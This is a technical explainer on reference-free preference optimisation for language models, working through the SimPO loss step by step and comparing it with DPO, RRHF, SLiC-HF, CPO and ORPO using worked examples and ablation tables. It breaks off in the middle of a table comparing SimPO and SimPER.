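# Reference-free preference optimisation: training language models with their own likelihood as the reward

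## Preference training, log-probabilities and the reference model

Reference-free preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Earlier methods need at least one further model: a reward model that scores answers, a frozen copy of the original model (the reference model) that serves as a baseline, or both. Reference-free methods use neither during training. They score an answer from the probabilities that the model being trained gives it, and such a score is called an implicit reward. The best-known example is Simple Preference Optimization, or SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024).

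### From token probabilities to the likelihood of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The version of GPT-2 used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Because the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, it is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

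Multiplying several hundred token probabilities, each below one, gives a number too small to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Peru, and the answer has the three tokens "It", "is" and "Lima", with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of the whole answer. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to a log-likelihood of −1.02. The average log-likelihood is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. A six-token answer in which each of these probabilities occurs twice has a log-likelihood of −2.04 but the same average. Every further token adds a negative number to the sum,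 so long answers tend to have a low log-likelihood whatever their content. Dividing by length (length normalisation) removes this penalty. Both figures measure how readily the model would produce the text, not the quality of the text.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

People find it hard to score answers consistently on a numerical scale. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem in early experiments, and in synthetic tests they found comparisons almost as useful as numerical scores. The usual unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

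The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, connects such labels to numerical rewards. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

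The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and 0.73 when the gap is 1. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO (below) depends on this property.

The formula treats disagreement between labellers as noise around a single shared reward, and labellers disagree often. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the people who labelled their training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A reward fitted to such data describes the preferences of a particular group of labellers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

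### The classical route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

The paper by Ouyang and colleagues describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and it remains the standard account of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors did the labelling. They first wrote model answers, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 in the ordinary supervised way, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers each, which gives between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. OpenAI then trained a separate network of 6 billion parameters, the reward model, to output one number per answer, with the loss

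−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The reward model's loss on a labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the label. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model generated answers to 31,000 unlabelled prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

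The last stage does not maximise the reward alone. It maximises

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model, here the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; in this case it is the average, over answers that the policy generates, of the log-likelihood under the policy minus the log-likelihood under the reference. The constant β sets the price of moving away. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for paying it. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid, and it preserves some randomness in the output. In their experiments on style it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged only the style.

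A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the trainers want. The reward model's score is a proxy because it predicts labellers' choices from a limited sample of those choices.

Overoptimisation is training a model past the point where increasing the proxy reward improves its answers. After that point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

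Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell. With more comparison data, the fall came later. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how far a policy should be allowed to move for a given amount of data. They concluded that this distance should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling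 the data allows little extra movement. Because both studies used a model in place of people, they provide good evidence for the shape of the curve but only weak evidence for where the score starts to fall when humans are the judges.

The labels themselves can also be a poor proxy for the aim of training, and changing the loss function does not correct this. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 human comparisons and found that it had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 and 84 per cent of cases. This was probably because copied summaries were easy to check for accuracy, and some labellers checked for little else.

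### DPO and the job of the reference model

In 2023 *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and put a single supervised loss in their place. The method is known as DPO. Its starting point is the same objective, reward minus KL penalty. For any given reward, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

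The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted: an answer whose reward exceeds another's by β gains a factor of about 2.7 on it. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, however, one can solve the formula for the reward:

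r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers of a pair, and it drops out of the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference counts. Putting the policy in training where π_opt stood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but an implicit reward replaces the network's score. The KL penalty's coefficient β is now the reward scale, the constant that multiplies the implicit reward.

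The reference model provides the baseline from which DPO measures rewards. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers are each 20 tokens long and have log-likelihoods of −20 and −15 under the reference model. After some training, the policy gives them −18 and −16. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 1, so with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the gap is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. At the start of DPO, the policy and reference are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss has no separate term for the KL penalty, which enters only through the reference model.

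After this training, the DPO reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability (−16) than the preferred one (−18). This matters because the policy generates answers without the reference model. Meng and colleagues found the same mismatch, using the average log-likelihood per token, in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's reward ranked correctly. This was their main argument for a reward without a reference model.

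Meng and colleagues also argued that SimPO takes less time and memory than DPO. DPO must run the reference model over both answers of every pair, and a standard implementation keeps that model in memory next to the policy. Compared with such an implementation, SimPO cut run time by roughly 20 per cent and peak memory per processor by about 10 per cent, using a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters on eight H100 processors. They concede in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if programmers ran the reference passes separately from training. These savings are modest, so the main reason to drop the reference model has to be the quality of the answers.

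Methods that train no separate reward model still optimise a proxy for quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning results described those win rates well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Training overoptimises a reward fitted to limited data, whether a separate network or the policy itself represents that reward.

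### Likelihood fitted to labels, and likelihood as the reward

SimPO keeps the preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry form. Its implicit reward is the policy's average log-likelihood per token, multiplied by β, and it sets a target margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO's core from an objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of closeness to a reference model. Although the reward is computed from the policy's own likelihood, outside labels still determine which answer's likelihood should rise.

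SimPO still needs preference feedback, and in its published experiments that feedback came from other models. For the runs that began from plain pretrained models, Meng and colleagues used *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 63,967 prompts with four answers each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), pairs are commonly made from these scores by taking the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. The GPT-4 scores track human preference only loosely. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on these scores alone picked the answer that humans had preferred in 66.8 per cent of cases, averaged over four human-labelled datasets.

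For the runs that began from instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model itself. A separate ranking model, PairRM, scored the answers, and the best and worst formed the preference pair. For their strongest model they replaced PairRM with a better reward model, ArmoRM, and report that this change alone improved results significantly. The SimPO loss contains no reward model, but in these runs a reward model selected the training pairs. Machine labelling remains common. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model as judge in place of human annotators, though the paper states that it does not aim to replace human judgement altogether.

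Other methods drop the labels and use the model's likelihood as the reward. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) analyses the simplest version, in which an answer's reward is its log-likelihood under the original model. Confidence scores such as self-certainty are variants of this reward. All of these rewards are self-derived, since they need only the model's own outputs and probabilities.

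SimPO and a self-derived reward train the model in opposite directions on the pair from the DPO example, where the chosen answer had an average log-likelihood of −0.9 and the rejected answer −0.8. SimPO's loss is high because the chosen answer has the lower value, so training raises its likelihood relative to the rejected answer's. A self-derived reward uses no preference label, so the rejected answer gets the higher reward and training moves probability towards it.

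Huang and colleagues call this movement sharpening, and they accept that it cannot create information the model lacks. They argue that it can still help because computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is intractable (NP-hard) in the worst case. A model may therefore give high probability to good answers that ordinary sampling seldom produces. In their tests, drawing up to 50 answers and keeping the most likely one often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The gain depends on likely answers also being good, and with a self-derived reward there are no outside labels to check this against.

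The two practices do not differ in whether they use a reference model. Huang and colleagues study two algorithms, only one of which uses one. SFT-Sharpening fine-tunes the model on its own most likely answers. RLHF-Sharpening keeps a KL penalty towards the original model and can use a loss close to DPO's, in which the difference between the model's own log-likelihoods for two answers replaces the preference label.

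| Method | What ranks the answers | Role of the frozen original model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model plus reinforcement learning | Outside labels, by way of the reward model | Baseline for the KL penalty |
| DPO | Outside labels | Baseline inside the loss |
| SimPO | Outside labels | None in the loss |
| SFT-Sharpening | The model's own likelihood | Generates and scores the answers |
| RLHF-Sharpening | The model's own likelihood | Scores the answers; baseline for the KL penalty |

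## The SimPO loss, computed step by step

SimPO's loss for one preference pair is

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, β is the reward scale and γ is the target margin. Meng and colleagues derived it from the DPO loss. They began with a mismatch between DPO's reward and the policy's own likelihoods, put the average log-likelihood in place of that reward, and then subtracted a margin. The following pair serves as the example throughout.

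| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 10 |
| Log-likelihood under the policy | −18 | −8 |
| Log-likelihood under the reference model | −22 | −9 |
| DPO reward (β = 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average log-likelihood under the policy | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| SimPO reward (β = 2) | −1.8 | −1.6 |

### The mismatch between DPO's reward and likelihood

The chosen answer's log-likelihood is 4 higher than under the reference model, and the rejected answer's is 1 higher. DPO therefore ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. The average log-likelihoods give the opposite order, corresponding to typical per-token probabilities of 0.41 for the chosen answer and 0.45 for the rejected one.

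The earlier figure of almost half comes from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs on which Meng and colleagues had trained a model with DPO. DPO's reward ranked the chosen answer higher in about 44,200 of them, and in 21,200 of those (48 per cent) the rejected answer had the higher average log-likelihood. The same was true of 51 per cent of the 16,300 pairs that DPO's reward ranked wrongly. DPO's ranking of a pair is therefore almost no help in predicting which answer has the higher average log-likelihood.

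Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found the same in models that other groups had trained and released. They defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Four preference-tuned models, two of them trained with DPO, scored 53 to 54 per cent on a common validation set with average log-likelihoods and 40 to 42 per cent with summed log-likelihoods. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The sums do worse partly because chosen answers tend to be longer.

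More training would not necessarily close this gap. Chen and colleagues worked out what a policy would look like after perfect DPO training, given the share α of raters who prefer the chosen answer:

log[ π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ] = log[ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] + (1/β) · log[ α / (1 − α) ]

In the example, the reference term is −22 + 9 = −13. If three-quarters of raters prefer the chosen answer, the second term is 10 × 1.1 = 11, and the total is −2. After perfect training, the rejected answer would still be about seven times as probable as the chosen one. The chosen answer would become more probable only if more than about 79 per cent of raters preferred it. Chen and colleagues also found that DPO seldom reverses the reference model's order in practice, so the reference model's likelihoods largely determine the final ranking.

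### From summed to average log-likelihood

The simplest way to remove the reference model is to use β times the policy's log-likelihood as the reward. In the example, the log-likelihood is −18 for the chosen answer and −8 for the rejected one. If the rejected answer's log-likelihood stayed the same, the chosen answer's would have to rise by 10 to match it, which means raising its typical probability per token from 0.41 to 0.67. The rejected answer reaches −8 with a typical probability of only 0.45 per token because it has half as many tokens.

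When the chosen answer is shorter, it usually has the higher sum before any training, so the pair contributes little to training. Training on sums therefore concentrates on pairs where the chosen answer is longer and inflates the probabilities of that answer's tokens. Meng and colleagues warn that this overcompensation increases the risk of degenerate text.

Dividing by length removes the handicap and gives SimPO's implicit reward:

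r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x)

For the pair in the table, the rewards are −1.8 and −1.6. Rewards are always negative, but this doesn't matter because the loss uses only their difference. The reward scale β is 2, compared with 0.1 for DPO, but SimPO divides it by the number of tokens. In a 200-token answer, each token's log-probability therefore has a weight of 0.01, which is within the range that people use for DPO.

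*RainbowPO* (2024) points out that an earlier method, CPO, had already dropped the reference model, and that another, ORPO, had already normalised by length. SimPO combines the two changes and adds a constant margin.

### The target margin

If the new reward went straight into the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on the pair would be −log σ(−1.8 + 1.6) = −log σ(−0.2) = 0.80. SimPO first subtracts γ from the reward gap. With γ = 1 the calculation is:

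- reward gap: −1.8 − (−1.6) = −0.2
- after the margin: −0.2 − 1 = −1.2
- loss: −log σ(−1.2) = −log 0.23 = 1.46

With the labels swapped, the same two texts would give a loss of 1.17.

Meng and colleagues took the idea of a margin from classification, where a wider margin between two classes often helps a classifier on new data. They also note that statisticians call such a constant a "home advantage" when they fit Bradley-Terry models to sports results. The comparison is imperfect because a football team plays at home whether or not it wins, whereas SimPO always puts the chosen answer at the disadvantage. When two answers have equal rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 0.27 probability of beating the other. These probabilities don't add up to one, so with a positive margin the expression no longer describes how people choose, and it is better to think of γ as a way to shape the loss.

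DPO has a margin too, although its usual formula hides it. Moving the reference terms to the end gives

−log σ( β log π(y⁺|x) − β log π(y⁻|x) − γ_ref ), where γ_ref = β log π_ref(y⁺|x) − β log π_ref(y⁻|x)

The reference model therefore sets a separate margin for each pair. In the example, the margin is 0.1 × (−13) = −1.3, and the loss is −log σ(−1.0 + 1.3) = 0.55, as before. Because the margin is negative, DPO can rank the pair correctly even though the policy gives the chosen answer a much lower log-likelihood than the rejected one. SimPO replaces these varying margins with one positive constant.

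### The gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters θ raises the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient that Meng and colleagues give is

∇L = −β · s · [ (1/|y⁺|) ∇log π(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|) ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

s = σ( γ − r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )

The term in brackets is the direction that raises the chosen answer's average log-likelihood and lowers the rejected answer's. The weight s, between 0 and 1, sets how much this pair contributes to the gradient. In the example, s = σ(1.2) = 0.77. Without the margin, it would be σ(0.2) = 0.55.

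SimPO gives each answer the same total weight, β · s = 1.54, spread over its tokens: 0.077 for each of the chosen answer's 20 tokens and 0.154 for each of the rejected answer's 10. DPO weights every token in both answers equally, here at 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043, so the longer answer has twice the total weight. Meng and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that DPO can exploit length, because long answers dominate the updates.

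*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a paper on confident errors after preference training, carries the gradient down to single tokens. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary before turning the scores into probabilities. For a token in the chosen answer that currently has probability p, gradient descent pushes the logit upwards in proportion to

(β/|y⁺|) · s · (1 − p)

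In the example, this is 0.046 for a token with probability 0.4 but only 0.004 for one with probability 0.95, so most of the direct push goes to tokens to which the policy gives low probability. These pushes act only on the outputs. Because all tokens share the model's parameters, the actual change in one token's probability also depends on the updates for the others.

### What γ/β means, and why training continues past it

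The reward gap equals γ when the chosen answer's average log-likelihood per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β. This difference is in nats, the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms. With β = 2 and γ = 1 it is 0.5 nats, so a typical token of the chosen answer is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. The example pair starts at −0.1 nats, so its difference would have to increase by 0.6 nats to reach 0.5.

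The SimPO loss still pushes the two answers' average log-likelihoods apart when they differ by γ/β. At that gap, the expression inside σ is zero, so the loss is 0.69 and the gradient weight is exactly 0.5. *The Alignment Paradox* incorrectly describes the push as persisting only until the gap reaches γ/β, and it applies the ratio to the log-likelihoods of whole answers instead of the averages. The table gives values for β = 2.

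| Gap in average log-likelihood (nats per token) | Reward gap | Loss, γ = 1 | Gradient weight, γ = 1 | Gradient weight, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A margin of 1 shifts the whole curve by 0.5 nats, so each pair has the weight it would have with no margin at a gap 0.5 nats smaller. The weight approaches zero but never reaches it, so the loss always falls a little further as the gap widens, whereas a hinge loss, max(0, γ − gap), would stop falling once the gap reached γ. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit how far SimPO moves the policy. The correction slightly strengthens the concern in *The Alignment Paradox* that margin losses drive logits to extremes whether or not the chosen answer is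 true.

β also controls how quickly the weight fades. Setting β = 10 and γ = 5 keeps the target at 0.5 nats and the weight there at 0.5. At a gap of 1 nat, however, the weight is 0.007 instead of 0.27. Two runs with the same γ/β can thus treat pairs beyond the target very differently.

### What each component contributes

Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation and the margin one at a time and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The scores below are length-controlled win rates (%), which correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Mistral-Base is the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after supervised fine-tuning, and Mistral-Instruct is the instruction-tuned release. In an appendix, they also added the same two components to DPO.

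| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO scores below plain DPO on both models, and Meng and colleagues report long, repetitive answers. Removing it made answers to AlpacaEval prompts 26 per cent longer on Mistral-Base but 6 per cent shorter on Mistral-Instruct. The win rate on Mistral-Instruct still fell by 13 points, so excess length cannot fully explain the worse results.

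The margin's contribution is less certain. Setting γ to zero lowers the win rate by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, where the full SimPO model's win rate has a standard deviation of 1.4. The tuned margin γ/β was much smaller on Mistral-Instruct, at 0.12 nats per token compared with 0.8 on Mistral-Base, so removing it there changed the loss very little.

The DPO rows give mixed evidence on whether removing the reference model helps. On Mistral-Base, DPO with length normalisation keeps its reference model and comes within half a point of SimPO, so nearly all of SimPO's advantage over DPO there could come from dividing by length. Meng and colleagues point out that the Mistral-Base training pairs have a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected answers in the Mistral-Instruct pairs are of similar length. On Mistral-Instruct, normalisation makes DPO 5 points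 worse, so SimPO leads plain DPO by 5.3 points and the normalised version by 10.4. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little from these additions because its reference model already supplies a margin for each pair.

Length normalisation also weakens the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-likelihood. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found a Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, of 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The supervised model before preference training had a value close to SimPO's. The 0.82 fits the earlier arithmetic, because training on sums has to raise per-token probabilities in long answers to make up for their length. The model trained without normalisation also tended to give the chosen answer a lower average than the rejected one when the chosen answer was shorter. DPO falls in between because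 the log-likelihoods under the policy and the reference both grow more negative with length, so part of the effect cancels in their ratio.

Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that these correlations do not predict how long a model's answers will be, since DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. A model can assign high per-token probabilities to long texts without writing longer texts itself.

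Meng and colleagues also varied γ between 0 and 2.4. As γ increased, SimPO's reward ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Increasing γ also reduced the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers, which can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards.

### Does the reward match generation?

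Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's results mainly to the match between its reward and the measure that guides generation, which they say is approximately the average log-likelihood. Later papers adopted this explanation. *MDPO* (2025) describes generation as approximately maximising this average, and *ConfPO* (2025), a method built on SimPO, presents SimPO as addressing the inconsistency between DPO's training and generation. Çağatan and Akgün write that SimPO's reward ranking aligns with the likelihood ranking at generation time.

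Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the best of them, often ranks whole answers by average log-likelihood, as do many multiple-choice tests. But chat models usually generate by sampling or greedy decoding, and neither computes this average. Meng and colleagues themselves sampled for AlpacaEval 2, at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 (a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely). They used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions.

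At a temperature of 1, the chance of sampling an answer depends on the sum of its token log-probabilities. In the example, the rejected answer is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen one. Suppose SimPO training moves the average log-probabilities to −0.6 for the chosen answer and −1.1 for the rejected one. SimPO then ranks the pair correctly, with a gap of exactly the target margin, γ/β. But the sums are −12 and −11, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely to be sampled. Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to length-normalised ranking accuracy, which is that it is unclear how anyone would sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

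Greedy decoding does not maximise the average log-probability either. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most likely second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an average of −0.60, which is lower than the −0.51 for the answer starting with B.

A narrower version of the claim holds. SimPO's reward depends only on the policy that will generate the answers, and when two answers have the same length, the average and the sum always rank them in the same order. DPO's reward can rank even equal-length answers differently from the policy. The sum is also a flawed way to compare answers of different lengths, since any particular long text is improbable simply because so many long texts are possible. The average is a reasonable compromise, but that is a weaker justification than a match with generation.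 SimPO's perfect agreement with average log-likelihood, which Meng and colleagues contrast with DPO's imperfect agreement, follows from the definition of the reward, so it is not evidence that the answers improve.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that SimPO and DPO share a different mismatch. A model writes from left to right, so a poor early token can lower the quality of everything after it, but both rewards weight early and late tokens equally. To find where differences in quality arise, they cut off the answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had a model finish them and scored the results with ArmoRM. The difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers appeared early and then levelled off.

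Their remedy is to truncate the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. In the example, the chosen answer would keep its first 10 tokens. Truncation raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.0 to 24.2 per cent on Mistral-Base and from 28.0 to 33.8 per cent on Llama-3-Base. But in a separate comparison of three Llama 3 settings, it gained 2.0 and 2.9 points in two and lost 2.8 points in the third, where it had also reversed the quality order in about 6 per cent of pairs.

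The gains seem to come from equal length rather than from the extra weight on early tokens. When Xiao and colleagues shortened both answers of each pair by the same proportion, which also puts more weight on the openings, SimPO did worse than with full answers. A method that gives early tokens more weight reduced SimPO's score from 20.0 to 12.5. When two answers have equal length, SimPO's reward and the sampling probability must rank them in the same order, so part of the gain may come from removing the mismatch between average and summed log-probability.

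A better likelihood ranking also doesn't guarantee better answers. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in preference training, while the policy was still close to the reference model, but became negatively correlated once the policy had moved far away. Similarly, in the experiment with γ, SimPO's reward kept ranking more held-out pairs correctly after the win rate had begun to fall.

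## Other reference-free losses and how to choose among them

SimPO was not the first loss to rank answers by the policy's own likelihood. Between April 2023 and March 2024 four groups published RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, all of which do so without a reference model in the loss. All four still need outside labels to determine which answer should win. They differ from SimPO, and from one another, in four choices:

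- whether they sum or average the log-likelihood
- whether they use a hinge loss or, like SimPO, a logistic one
- whether the chosen answer has to win by a margin
- whether they add a supervised term, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a good answer

| Loss | Likelihood | Curve | Margin | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF (2023) | Averaged | Hinge | None | Yes |
| SLiC-HF (2023) | Summed | Hinge | Constant | Yes |
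| CPO (2024) | Summed | Logistic | None | Yes |
| ORPO (2024) | Averaged, then converted to odds | Logistic | None | Yes |
| SimPO (2024) | Averaged | Logistic | Constant | No |

SimPO alone has no supervised term, so its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' average log-likelihoods. In the formulas below, ℓ is an answer's log-likelihood, a is its average log-likelihood per token, and p = e^a is its typical token probability. A plus marks the chosen answer and a minus the rejected one.

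### The forerunners

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, wanted a simpler replacement for PPO, which in its standard form keeps four models in memory. Their loss for a pair is

max(0, a⁻ − a⁺) − ℓ⁺

With more than two answers to a prompt, the first term becomes a sum over all pairs and the second applies to the best answer. The answers can come from any source, including other models and people. Yuan and colleagues left out the margin because results were good without it and tuning it took time. Multiplying the ranking term by 10 or 100 made results worse. On dialogue data from the AI company Anthropic, with a 7-billion-parameter model, human raters preferred RRHF's answers to PPO's in 27 per cent of comparisons and PPO's in 25 per cent, and the rest were ties. The trained model's reward scores came close to those of the best answers in its training samples, so Yuan and colleagues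 describe the method as learning to imitate best-of-n sampling.

SLiC-HF uses summed log-likelihoods and a margin δ:

max(0, δ − ℓ⁺ + ℓ⁻) − λ ℓ_target

The target text is either a human-written answer or the model's own best-ranked sample, and λ sets the weight of the supervised term. This term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but needs no second copy of the model. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) set δ to 1 and trained a 770-million-parameter summariser on samples ranked by an 11-billion-parameter model. Human judges preferred its summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66 per cent of comparisons. However, its summaries were longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two systems scored about the same when length was controlled.

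Zhao and colleagues also trained directly on human-labelled pairs, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. They suspect this happened because other models had written the summaries in those pairs. Summed likelihoods may have contributed, but the same loss converged when the model trained on its own samples, so the source of the pairs seems to have mattered more.

CPO came out of machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, argued that supervised training limits a translator to the quality of its reference translations, which are often flawed. For translation into English, one automatic quality model rated the output of their 13-billion-parameter system above the human translation 73 per cent of the time. They built pairs from the best and worst of three versions (GPT-4's, their own model's and the human one), so a rejected translation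 could still be good. The loss is

−log σ( β ℓ⁺ − β ℓ⁻ ) − ℓ⁺

Xu and colleagues derive the first term from DPO by assuming that the reference model gives every answer the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. No ordinary language model does this. Even one that picked tokens uniformly at random would give a 20-token answer far less probability than a 10-token one, so DPO with that reference would contain a length correction that CPO lacks. Xu and colleagues also prove that the first term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal policy as the reference. The supervised term keeps the model close to the preferred translations.

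ORPO merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on chosen answers only and found that the rejected answers became more likely as well, because both kinds of answer belong to the same domain. They therefore added a penalty to the supervised loss:

supervised loss − λ log σ( log[ p⁺/(1 − p⁺) ] − log[ p⁻/(1 − p⁻) ] )

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the answer, and Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main runs. Using odds multiplies each answer's gradient by 1/(1 − p), a factor of 1.7 at p = 0.4 and 10 at p = 0.9. They say this amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the factor is larger when it is high. Their Mistral model, trained on UltraFeedback alone, reached a win rate of 12.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0 per cent for Zephyr, a Mistral model that had supervised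 training and then DPO.

### Later changes to SimPO

SimPO requires trainers to choose β and γ, and the best γ varies from model to model. SimPER removes both constants. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, use the loss

p⁻ − p⁺

The quantity p is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Trainers still have to choose the learning rate and the number of steps. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

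| Model | SimPO | SimPER |
|---|---|---|
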